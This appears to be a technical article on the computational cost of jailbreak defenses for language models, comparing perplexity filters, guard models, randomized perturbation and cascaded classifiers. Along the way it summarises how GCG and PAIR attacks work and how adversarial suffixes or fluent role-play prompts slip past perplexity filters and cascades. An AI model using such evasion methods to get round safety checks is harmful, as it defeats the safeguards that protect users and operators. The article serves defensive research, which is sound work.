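# The computational cost of jailbreak defenses: perplexity filters, self-examination, randomized perturbation and multi-step pipelines compared

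## Where the time goes when a language model answers, and where defenses add to it

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a bomb. Training does not stop every such prompt, so developers also use defenses that run while the model is answering. Some screen the prompt, some check the answer, and some run the model several times and compare the results. All of them use extra time, computation or memory. The extra amount ranges from almost nothing to many times what the answer itself requires, depending on the defense and on how the model produces text.

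### Jailbreaks and how researchers score them

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of attacks and defenses, defines the attacker's task as finding a prompt P, for a given harmful goal G, such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True. LLM(P) is the model's answer, and JUDGE is a function that determines whether the answer meets the goal. The prompt can be any string of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, so attacks can take very different forms.

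The GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, an often gibberish string found by automated search. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed the search to make the reply begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", because a model that starts this way will usually go on to comply. Their algorithm uses gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the reply, to select possible replacements in the suffix. It tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The search needs access to the model's weights, but the resulting suffixes transfer to models whose weights are secret. Success rates reached 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% against Claude.

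*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a method in which one language model attacks another. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker uses all three to write another prompt. The prompts are fluent and resemble those people write by hand, such as a role-play or an appeal to authority. PAIR needs no access to the target's weights. On the open model Vicuna-13B, it took ten queries per successful jailbreak, compared with about 256,000 for GCG.

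A defense can stop one of these attacks and have no effect on the other. In JailbreakBench, a filter that blocks improbable wording cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 80% to 3% but left PAIR's at 69%.

These percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer despite any defense. The rate depends heavily on how answers are judged. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced a widely used version of that filter, counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". When Chao and colleagues compared judges for JailbreakBench with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 examples, a phrase-matching judge agreed with the experts on 56% of them and the language model Llama-3-70B agreed on about 91%.

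The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two attacks. The PAIR paper reported success rates on Vicuna of 88% for PAIR and 56% for GCG. JailbreakBench used the same hundred harmful behaviors and the same main attack settings, but reported 69% for PAIR and 80% for GCG. The visible difference is that the PAIR paper used Llama Guard as the judge, while JailbreakBench used Llama-3-70B.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a defense blocks, and it depends on which harmless requests the testers choose. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of jailbreak defenses, used both everyday instructions and harmless requests that sound toxic. Even without a defense, models refuse some harmless requests. In JailbreakBench, undefended Llama-2 refused more than 60% of 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics, and undefended Vicuna refused 9%, so a count of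 refusals alone cannot show how many a defense caused.

### One request, from prompt to answer

A model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, stores intermediate results for each in the KV cache, and produces the first token of the answer. In decoding, it generates the rest one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. The cache keeps the model from having to process the whole text again at every step.

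Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the first token of the answer. It consists mostly of prefill and any time in a queue. Total response time is then roughly:

response time = time to first token + (tokens written × time per token)

Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a server produces across all the requests it is handling. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual targets for live services. The first token should arrive within 0.5 to 2 seconds for chat services and in less than 0.2 seconds for coding assistants and voice agents, and later tokens should follow every 50 to 100 milliseconds. A defense that delays the first token by 300 milliseconds could therefore fit within a chatbot's target, but the delay alone would exceed a voice agent's.

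A language model reads a prompt much faster than it writes an answer. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, timed both stages for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on one A100, a data-center graphics processor (GPU). Prefill, the reading stage, took 1.24 seconds for a 4,096-token prompt. Writing took about 45 milliseconds per token, so the model could have written only about 27 tokens in that time. With a 64-token prompt and a 128-token answer, prefill took 46 milliseconds out of a total of nearly 5.8 seconds.

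In that last case, reading 64 tokens took about as long as writing one. For each pass through the network, the GPU has to fetch the same model weights from its memory, whether the pass handles one token or several dozen. Lian and colleagues work out the limits for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100. The weights fill 14 gigabytes and the memory delivers 2,039 gigabytes per second, so one pass takes at least about 7 milliseconds, and a single conversation cannot run faster than about 145 tokens per second. The GPU's arithmetic units could handle roughly 10,000 tokens per second, so they spend most of their time waiting for data when the model writes for a single user.

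During prefill, the chip fetches the model's weights once for the whole prompt. Once the prompt is long enough, arithmetic limits speed instead of memory. The online textbook How To Scale Your Model, in *All About Transformer Inference*, puts that point at about 240 tokens for Google's TPU v5e chip. Below it, extra input tokens add little time. *SPAD* (2025), a study of specialized hardware, likewise finds that memory speed matters more when prompts are very short.

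The time a defense adds therefore usually depends more on how many tokens it writes than on how many it reads. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) models decoding time as proportional to output length. A check that reads a short prompt and replies with one word needs only one or two passes. If the same check first writes 200 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 200 passes, which would take nine seconds on the 32-billion-parameter model above.

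### Why several requests can take little longer than one

Because the arithmetic units stand idle during decoding, a server can decode several requests together, which is called batching. One fetch of the weights then serves the whole batch. Each request still has its own cache, and the GPU has to fetch all of them. For small batches, How To Scale Your Model gives this lower bound:

time per step = (batch size × cache size + size of the weights) / memory bandwidth

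The textbook applies it to Llama 2-13B on eight TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens of context per request. With the original cache, a step takes 4.98 milliseconds for one request and 12.13 for eight, so eight answers take more than twice as long as one. If the cache is a fifth of that size (later Llama models made a similar reduction), a step takes 4.17 milliseconds for one request and 5.60 for eight, so eight answers take about a third longer than one.

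Measurements also show that processing requests in batches adds little time per step. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on 256 math problems using one H100, a newer GPU than the A100. The model generated 24.1 tokens per second with one request at a time and 653.5 in batches of 32, so a batch of 32 took only about a fifth longer than a single request. Some of this gain probably came from sharing software overhead, since 24 tokens per second is far below what memory speed allows for a model of this size. But *Sangam* (2026), which used a dedicated serving engine, also found that the time per step for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B increased only gradually up to a batch of 64.

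Serving software can affect throughput as much as batch size does. When *Inference for Reasoning Models* ran the same model and problems on the same GPU with the serving engine vLLM, throughput rose to 13,392 tokens per second, about 20 times that of the batches of 32. The overhead a researcher measures with simple code may therefore be a poor estimate of the overhead on a production server.

*SnowballCost* (2026) concludes that the gain from sharing the model's weights across a batch must shrink as answers get longer, because each sequence has its own cache, which keeps growing. Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Memory Gap*, found that throughput levels off in large batches because memory bandwidth runs out; the plateau had earlier been attributed to limits on arithmetic. A defense that runs ten copies of a prompt may hardly slow the user down on an idle GPU, but on a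 busy server nine of those copies take up places in the batch that could have gone to other users.

### Waiting time, computation and memory

With the ten copies, the user may wait only slightly longer while the operator runs up to ten times the computation, so it helps to measure each kind of overhead separately. The *SoK* survey by Wang and colleagues measures extra delay as the average response time with the defense minus the average without it, and extra memory as the increase in peak GPU memory. Neither figure measures compute overhead, the additional computation a defense uses whether or not anyone waits for it.

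A defense that adds computing time does not always need more memory. The survey found that SmoothLLM, which reruns the model already on the GPU, needed no extra memory. A guard model, a separate model trained to judge whether prompts or answers are harmful, needs memory for its own weights, about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters at the usual precision. If it shares a GPU with the main model, it leaves less room for other requests' caches, so the server can batch fewer requests.

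How long the user waits depends on the critical path, the chain of steps that must finish before the user sees the answer. Suppose a check on the prompt takes 300 milliseconds and the model needs 500 to produce its first token. The user waits 800 milliseconds if the model starts after the check, but 500 if both start together and the check does not slow the model down. The amount of computation is the same in both cases.

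OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* recommends a blocking check, which finishes before the main model starts, where starting the model would be too costly or risky. It recommends running the check and the model in parallel where speed matters more than wasted work. OpenAI's software runs them in parallel by default, but OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens or called tools by the time a check stops it.

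A check on the finished answer cannot avoid the delay in this way. Without a defense, the first token of the 128-token answer from Qwen2.5-32B is ready after 46 milliseconds, and the user can read along as the model writes. With a check that needs the complete text, the user sees nothing for 5.8 seconds plus the duration of the check. The survey's definition of extra delay includes only the duration of the check, not the time the user waits for text that would otherwise have appeared earlier.

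Even by that measure, Wang and colleagues found that the same guard model consistently added more delay when run after the answer than before it. A prompt check can stop a request before the model writes anything, and some prompt checks in their tests made the average response to attack prompts faster than with no defense.

### Four families of defense

The survey lists more than forty defenses, most of which belong to one of four families. A smaller group outside these families inspects the model's internal signals while it runs, which requires access to its weights.

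Input filters check the prompt before it reaches the model and can block it. The perplexity filter blocks prompts that a language model assigns a very low probability, while other filters use small classifiers or guard models.

Self-examination uses the answering model, or another copy of it, to check whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. Self Defense runs this check after the answer is complete, whereas SelfDefend uses a second copy to check the prompt while the first generates the answer.

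Randomized perturbation runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results, on the theory that an adversarial suffix stops working when some of its characters change. SmoothLLM takes a vote over the answers, so it acts after the model has written them and before the user sees one. JailbreakBench tested it with ten copies and 10% of the characters altered.

Multi-step pipelines link several checks or model calls, or have a guard model write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They can run before the answer, after it, or both, and any step that uses an earlier step's output has to wait for that step to finish.

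## What counting tokens and model calls predicts

The four families of defense differ mainly in how many extra model calls they make and how much text each call takes in and produces. These counts, together with the size and speed of the models, give a rough estimate of the compute and time a defense needs before anyone runs an experiment.

### An undefended answer

For every token it reads or writes, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition:

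computation ≈ 2 × parameters × (tokens read + tokens written)

*Block Transformer* (2024) applies the formula to a model with 7 billion parameters and gets about 14 billion operations per token. The formula omits part of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with those before it. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting electrocardiograms, gives the missing terms, which for prefill grow with the square of the prompt's length. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 2-7B, they add just over 1% to the computation for a 600-token request, but nearly 40% to the computation for reading a 10,000-token prompt. The short formula is therefore accurate enough for ordinary chat but underestimates the computation for long documents.

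For time, if there is no queue, the earlier formula can be written in terms of speeds:

response time ≈ prompt tokens / prefill speed + answer tokens / decoding speed

A model that reads 10,000 tokens per second and writes 50 would take 0.02 seconds to process a 200-token prompt (prefill) and 8 seconds to generate a 400-token answer (decoding). These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements. The prompt accounts for a third of the 600 tokens but only about a four-hundredth of the time, so a defense that mostly reads can add a lot of computation with little delay.

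### What each defense adds

A perplexity score needs only the probability of each token in the prompt, which the model computes in one prefill pass without generating any text. In the example, the score adds 0.02 seconds, or 0.25% of the response time. If the same model computes it in a separate pass, the token count also rises by 200, or 33%.

A one-word check of the prompt also needs instructions, say 50 tokens, so the model reads 250 tokens in total. It writes about 5, allowing for formatting around the verdict. That takes 0.125 seconds, of which 0.1 is for writing. An operator can avoid generating any tokens by comparing the scores the model gives to "safe" and "unsafe" as its next token, as Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) did with the guard model Llama Guard in *HE-Guardrail*. In the example, this would reduce the delay to 0.025 seconds.

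A one-word check of the answer processes the answer's 400 tokens and 50 tokens of instructions, then generates 5 tokens. This adds 0.145 seconds and increases the token count by 76%. The user sees the first word after 8.165 seconds instead of 0.02 because the answer stays hidden until it passes the check.

Running N altered copies of the prompt, as SmoothLLM does, multiplies the tokens by N. Erase-and-check, which tests versions of a prompt with some tokens removed, multiplies the tokens used for checking rather than for answering. Ten copies use 6,000 tokens and take 80.2 seconds if run one after another. If there is spare capacity to run them in a single batch, the model reads the 2,000 prompt tokens in 0.2 seconds and then writes all ten answers in 8 seconds, the same time it takes to write one.

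The table lists these illustrative figures and adds those for a prompt check that writes 200 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. Each check runs on the main model, which starts its answer only after any prompt check has finished.

| Defense | Extra tokens read | Extra tokens written | Extra response time | Extra tokens, % | First text visible after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 s | 0% | 0.02 s |
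| Perplexity score | 200 | 0 | 0.02 s | 33% | 0.04 s |
| One-word prompt check | 250 | 5 | 0.125 s | 43% | 0.145 s |
| Prompt check with reasoning | 250 | 205 | 4.125 s | 76% | 4.145 s |
| One-word answer check | 450 | 5 | 0.145 s | 76% | 8.165 s |
| Ten copies, one batch | 1,800 | 3,600 | 0.18 s | 900% | 8.2 s |
| Ten copies, in sequence | 1,800 | 3,600 | 72.18 s | 900% | 80.2 s |

The ranking of the defenses depends on which cost is measured. The prompt check with reasoning and the one-word answer check both process 455 extra tokens, but the prompt check adds 28 times as much delay because it writes 205 tokens rather than 5. Running ten copies in a batch adds only slightly more time than the answer check but twelve times as many tokens. Response times are similar for the answer check and the one-word prompt check, but a user who reads along as the model writes would notice the answer check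 far more.

Neither column exactly predicts an operator's bill. *Minions* (2025), which studies how to divide work between a device and the cloud, models the cost of a cloud request as the tokens read plus α times the tokens written, with α at most about 5. At α = 5, the undefended answer costs 2,200 units. The perplexity score adds 9% instead of 33%, the answer check adds 22%, and the prompt check with reasoning adds 58%. Ten copies still add 900%, because they multiply the tokens read and written equally.

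Percentages also depend on the length of the answer. Suppose the model writes only 20 tokens, as it might in a refusal. The undefended response takes 0.42 seconds, so the one-word prompt check's delay of 0.125 seconds now adds 30% to the time instead of 1.6%. The check also adds 116% to the token count instead of 43%. The answer check has less to read, so it adds 34% to the token count instead of 76%. A researcher who tests on questions with short answers will therefore report a much higher percentage increase in time for a prompt check than one who tests on essays, even if both measure the same delay.

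### Steps in sequence and in parallel

For a chain of k calls, where call i takes time tᵢ and uses computation cᵢ:

time in sequence = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ

time in parallel = the largest of t₁, t₂, …, tₖ

computation in either case = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

Suppose a pipeline computes a perplexity score, checks the prompt, generates the answer and then checks the answer. Run in sequence, these steps take 0.02 + 0.125 + 8.02 + 0.145 = 8.31 seconds. Running the first two steps while the main model generates the answer reduces the total to 8.165 seconds, but the last check must wait for the finished answer. Both arrangements process 1,510 tokens, two and a half times as many as without defenses.

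Running steps in parallel saves little time here because the early checks are short, but it saves much more when a check writes out its reasoning. A prompt check that does so takes 4.125 seconds, which brings the response time to 12.145 seconds if the check runs before the answer is generated. If the two run in parallel, the whole answer is ready after 8.02 seconds, the same as with no defense, although the user sees no text for the first 4.125 seconds. By then the model has written about 200 tokens, which are wasted if the check flags the prompt as harmful.

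The parallel formula assumes that the calls do not compete for the same hardware. Min and colleagues measured what it takes to meet that condition on a server that works on encrypted prompts it cannot read. They ran each of three guards alongside Llama-3-8B as it wrote answers of up to 200 tokens. Every guard finished before the answer did, so none added any delay. But the separate copy of Llama Guard occupied a second GPU and about 140 gigabytes of memory, a figure that encryption inflates. Packing the guard and the main model into the same encrypted data removed the need for extra memory and still added no delay, but it reduced the number of requests the server could take at a time from 16 to 8.

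### Smaller models and reused prefill

The token percentages so far assume that the main model does the checking. If a different model does it, computation scales with that model's number of parameters. A scoring model one-hundredth the size of the main model would reduce the perplexity score's share of computation from 33% to 0.3%, but its separate weights would take up memory, and it might be less accurate at identifying improbable text.

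In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers of different sizes at Anthropic to detect dangerous prompts. The four smaller ones needed about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the largest. The researchers also tested probes, which are simple classifiers that take the main model's internal activations as input and so don't have to process the text again. They estimate that a probe needs about 0.1% as much compute as the largest classifier, but call this figure illustrative because the true one depends on confidential details of the model. One type of probe performed better than the 2% classifier but worse than the 9% one. The test prompts came from attackers who weren't trying to defeat these detectors, so the comparison doesn't show that a probe would perform as well against attackers who were.

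The main model's prefill can also do most of the computation for a perplexity score. The formula in *LEAP-LLM* counts the output layer, which produces next-token probabilities, only once per prompt, because generation needs those probabilities only after the last token. A perplexity score needs them at every position. In a model with Llama 2-7B's dimensions, the output layer takes about 0.26 billion operations per position, or 52 billion for 200 tokens. The whole undefended request takes 8.4 trillion, so computing the score during the normal prefill adds about 0.6%, instead of the 33% added by a separate pass through a model of the same size.

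An answer check can reuse even more of the KV cache, which covers the whole conversation once the model has written its answer. If the operator appends the safety question to the end, the model has only 50 new tokens to read and 5 to write. That reduces the extra tokens from 76% to 9%, and the delay from 0.145 to 0.105 seconds. The delay falls less because most of it came from writing the verdict.

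The cache can be reused only up to the first token where the two texts differ. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of "I like dogs" and "I like cats", which can share the cache only for their first two tokens. Placing a safety question before the conversation therefore prevents reuse of the conversation's cache, though requests can still share the cache for the question itself. Randomly altered copies of a prompt can share the cache only for the text before the first alteration, which is usually near the beginning.

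Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a check at Uber whose verdict is a single token, so nearly all of the computation is prefill. About 93% of its input is a fixed preamble whose cache every request can use. Without that cache, the check would take about fourteen times as much computation as processing the request alone.

A checker with different weights normally cannot use the main model's cache, because the cached results depend on the main model's weights. This is true even if the only difference is a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that specializes a model for one task. *Activated LoRA* (2025) avoids the problem with an adapter that takes effect only where the check begins, so the results for earlier text stay the same. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) extends the reuse to both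 directions in the vLLM engine. If the adapter processes a prompt first, the main model can start from the adapter's cache, so checking the prompt adds almost no extra prompt processing.

Activated adapters save more time as the conversation gets longer. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) tested two adapters, one that identifies the type of harm in an answer and one that corrects it, with a 2-billion-parameter Granite model on a consumer GPU. Ordinary adapters recomputed the cache twice per turn. With activated adapters, the time to first token stayed constant over five turns.

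### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and a costlier one only on suspicious cases. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and the first passes a share p of requests on to the second, then:

expected cost per request = c₁ + p × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues use this formula for jailbreak detection. Ahuja (2026), in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*, derives the break-even point. The cascade costs less than running the second check on everything as long as

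p < 1 − c₁ / c₂

*CT0* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model that can either classify a request after one reading or write out an answer, and applies the same rule to measured times.

Suppose a cascade checks every request's perplexity score first and sends 5% of requests on to the prompt check with reasoning. The average delay is 0.02 + 0.05 × 4.125 = 0.23 seconds, compared with 4.125 if every request went straight to the reasoning check, though 95% of requests wait an extra 0.02 seconds and the rest wait more than 4. The saving in tokens is smaller. The cascade adds an average of 200 + 0.05 × 455 = 223 tokens per request, an increase of 37%, compared with 76% for the reasoning check alone. The cascade saves time until more than 99% of requests reach the second check, but it saves tokens only while fewer than 56% do.

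Most of those 223 tokens come from the first check, which runs on every request. With a scoring model one-hundredth the size, the cascade's extra computation would fall from 37% to 4%. Probes suit the first stage because they need so little computation. If a probe uses 0.1% of the main model's computation and sends 5% of prompts to a classifier as large as the main model, the total is 5.1%. Cunningham and colleagues found that using a probe or a single retrained layer as the first stage cut the computation needed for detection more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. Developers have since built such cascades for production models, and Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% additional compute for a two-stage system, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor.

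The value of p depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it from harmless requests alone because they assume harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic. But a benchmark may contain as many attacks as harmless requests. If the first check sends 5% of the harmless requests and all of the attacks to the second, p is 52.5%, and the average delay in the example rises from 0.23 to about 2.2 seconds with no change in the defense.

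Operators can lower p by changing the threshold for suspicion, but then the first check has to be right more often. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses two thresholds, so that the first check decides the clearly harmless and clearly harmful cases and passes on only those in between. Ahuja asks when any threshold can satisfy both a compute limit and an accuracy requirement. In the worked example, the small model is right 60% of the time, the large one is right 95% of the time, and the cascade may make up to 2 percentage points more errors than the large model alone. If the small model uses more than about 65% as much compute as the large one, no threshold works, even if the small model's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Below about 6%, a cascade can save compute even if that confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right, but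 only by passing on about 94% of cases.

A first stage that votes over N samples runs once for each sample, so c₁ becomes N × c₁. In Ahuja's case, where the large model takes 30 times as much compute as the small one, the most samples worth running is somewhere between 2 and 20, depending on how much the extra samples improve the decision.

Ahuja's accuracy figures are for a fixed workload, but an attacker can look for prompts that the first check passes with confidence, so the stronger check never runs on them. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this, and it limits what their results on fixed test sets can show about a cascade's robustness.

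### When the server is busy

The estimate of 8.2 seconds for ten copies depends on spare capacity. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula that shows where that capacity ends, for short texts on a single chip:

time per token = the larger of (size of the weights / memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size / arithmetic speed)

Only the second term grows with the number of requests. Extra copies cause no delay until the batch reaches the size at which the two terms are equal. Beyond that size, they slow down every request in the batch without increasing the number of tokens the chip produces per second.

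On the TPU v5e, that critical batch size is about 240, the same as the critical number of tokens in a prompt. A server at this limit could handle 240 ordinary requests, or 24 if the defense ran ten copies of each. The nine extra copies cost the operator very little when the server has a single user, but with 240 users the defense would need ten times as many chips to keep the same speed. The token count per request is the same in both cases, but it is a good guide to cost only with 240 users.

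The limit comes sooner with long texts because of the caches. In the Llama 2-13B example from How To Scale Your Model, with the smaller cache, eight copies added only about a third to a single user's time per step. If eight users each run eight copies, the batch grows from 8 to 64 and the time per step from 5.60 to 17.04 milliseconds, so everyone's answer takes about three times as long. Running those 64 copies takes 112 of the 128 gigabytes of memory, and thirty users with eight copies each would need 348 gigabytes.

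A phone or laptop serves only one user, which leaves some of its computing capacity idle. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) measured how much safety checking fits into that capacity. They paired the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a check that judges the answer after every token. A separate guard of the same size increased the time per token by 84–89%, because the GPU had to fetch a second set of weights and a second cache. Their own method, ToRA, runs the check through the upper half of the main model's layers and fetches the shared weights once for both generation and checking. It increased the time per token by 2.8–4.0% and detected nearly as many unsafe answers as the separate guard (83.6% against 84.7%, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of safe answers).

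However, the researchers needed custom GPU code to use the idle capacity and reach the low figure. When they shared the cache but ran the two computations with standard software, the check still added 15–52%.

A check can also slow down other users' requests. How To Scale Your Model describes servers on which the prefill of one request pauses the decoding of all the others. In the example, reading 450 tokens for an answer check would delay the other requests by 45 milliseconds, the time it takes to write about two tokens. Large operators can avoid this by running prefill and decoding on separate machines.

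### What the estimate leaves out

These formulas give better estimates with speeds measured on the server being used than with published peak speeds, because real systems reach 20–50% of their theoretical peak throughput, according to *Inference Arithmetic*, an engineer's guide to such estimates.

The formulas also leave out network delay. A 20-millisecond round trip to another machine would double the delay from the perplexity score. Pal and colleagues wanted 90% of their checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models hosted by outside providers could not meet that target consistently because of network and serving overhead, so the team ran an open model on its own hardware.

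A formula with fixed speeds also leaves out queueing, so it gives the same delay at every load. On one accelerator, Uber's check took a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds at loads between 5 and 50 requests per second, but the slowest 1% of checks took at least 77 milliseconds at the lowest load and 104 at the highest. The formula leaves out loading time as well. If the operator loads a guard model into GPU memory only when a request needs it, the first user has to wait for all the model's weights to transfer.

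Finally, a defense that blocks a prompt saves the cost of answering it. If a share b of prompts is blocked before the main model starts, the average response time with the one-word prompt check is:

0.125 + (1 − b) × 8.02 seconds

The check shortens the average response time once it blocks more than 1.6% of prompts, provided the model would otherwise have answered them in full. It must block more than 42.5% to save tokens as well. If half the prompts in a test set are attacks and the check blocks them all, the average response time falls to about 4.1 seconds. The defense then appears to make the model almost twice as fast, although it adds an eighth of a second to each harmless request.

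## Experiments on perplexity filters and small input classifiers

A perplexity filter runs the prompt through a language model once and generates no text, so it required the least computation of the checks estimated above. In experiments, it catches most gibberish suffixes but almost no readable jailbreaks. Small trained classifiers take about as little time and catch some readable jailbreaks, depending on their training data.

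### How a perplexity filter scores a prompt

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt x of t tokens:

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here p is the probability that the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. Suppose a prompt has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity, which is 1 divided by the cube root of that product, is 10. The model predicts these tokens about as well as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens each time. If an unusual third token has a probability of 0.00002 instead, the perplexity rises to 100.

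*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports perplexities from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237, and "This film is goodd" 1,045. The typo raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does.

A whole-prompt filter blocks a prompt if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. Because the score is an average, a long ordinary text can hide a short strange one. If 100 tokens with a perplexity of 20 precede a 10-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 33. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring each short stretch separately and blocking the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold.

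### Tests on adversarial suffixes

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain et al.) tested both filters on five open chat models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. It set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter lets all of those requests through and the model has to refuse them. The windowed filter used windows of 10 tokens.

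Without a filter, GCG suffixes succeeded 70% to 96% of the time on three models, and 4% and 12% of the time on the other two. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of the suffixed prompts on one model and none on the rest, while the windowed filter missed none.

The filters also blocked ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the average false positive rate was 6.3% for the whole-prompt filter and 8.9% for the windowed one. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one harmless request in ten, and suggested sending flagged prompts to another defense, such as paraphrasing. The filter would then be the first stage of a cascade, and on average fewer than one harmless prompt in ten would require the second stage's computation.

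A threshold set at the maximum perplexity in a reference set depends on a single prompt. The *SoK* survey by Wang and colleagues used the same rule with JailbreakBench prompts, scored by Llama-2-7B. Their filter blocked fewer harmless prompts than any other defense they tested but let through 62% of GCG prompts. The suffixes and scoring models also differed between the two studies, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

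An attacker who knows about the filter can search for suffixes that also have low perplexity. Jain and colleagues simulated this by changing the quantity that GCG minimizes:

loss = (1 − α) × loss for the target reply + α × loss for perplexity

As α increased, the suffixes became more natural but soon stopped working as jailbreaks. At α = 0.1, the highest setting at which the attack still worked, nearly all of the suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate without the filter from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. At most about a third of the shorter attacks could therefore have both passed the filter and succeeded. The researchers attribute the filter's resistance to the weakness of the search methods available in 2023, so it may not hold against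 better ones.

### Adding the length of the prompt

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, looked for a way to reduce the false alarms. They used GPT-2 to score about 175,000 harmless prompts, 1,407 prompts produced with GCG, and 79 human-written jailbreaks for GPT-4. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, especially those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or foreign words. GCG prompts are longer because each consists of a full request and a suffix.

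The researchers therefore trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and token count. They used LightGBM, a program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Such a classifier can learn to treat high perplexity as suspicious only in longer prompts.

They compared methods by their F2 score, which counts a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm:

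F2 = 5 × attacks caught / (5 × attacks caught + 4 × attacks missed + false alarms)

The best single threshold, at a perplexity of about 1,000, scored 87.2% on the test set, and the two-number classifier scored 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of 359 working GCG prompts. Together with the F2 score, these counts imply one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. However, most of the harmless prompts came from question-answering and instruction datasets rather than live chats, and the attacks used GCG's default settings, so they weren't designed to evade the classifier.

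It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set.

### Why fluent jailbreaks pass at any threshold

The human-written jailbreaks had perplexities similar to ordinary text. If a jailbreak has lower perplexity than most harmless prompts, any threshold low enough to block it will also block most harmless prompts. PAIR and other attacks that use a language model to write their prompts also produce text with ordinary perplexity, without having to optimize for it.

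In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested this on 100 readable jailbreaks, including role-plays and invented scenarios, from more than 40 public sources. They ran the prompts on six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and tried five thresholds. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks. These records cover only 100 distinct prompts. However, the attacks scored at or below the range of harmless text, so no other threshold would have worked better on these prompts.

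On a broad mix of attacks, a perplexity filter can do worse than blocking prompts at random. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested a GPT-2 filter with the AdvBench threshold on 1,844 attacks, including GCG, and 9,543 harmless prompts. The filter caught 9.1% of the attacks and, judging by the published precision, blocked about 9.7% of the harmless prompts. On a second collection, which included many role-play jailbreaks, it caught 0.3% of the attacks and blocked about 15% of the harmless prompts.

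Using a larger scoring model doesn't help a perplexity filter catch fluent jailbreaks. A better language model predicts fluent text more accurately, so there is no reason to expect it to give a well-written jailbreak a higher perplexity. Llama-2-7B has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but the filter that Wang and colleagues built on it let through every prompt from all eight attacks other than GCG. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports the same pattern on five of those attacks for a perplexity filter that took 0.20 seconds and 21.5 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with about half a gigabyte for the GPT-2 filter.

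Taking the perplexity score from the main model's own prefill adds almost no computation, but it doesn't make the filter better at catching readable attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studied attacks hidden in material the model retrieves, such as emails. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text.

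### Small classifiers that learn from examples

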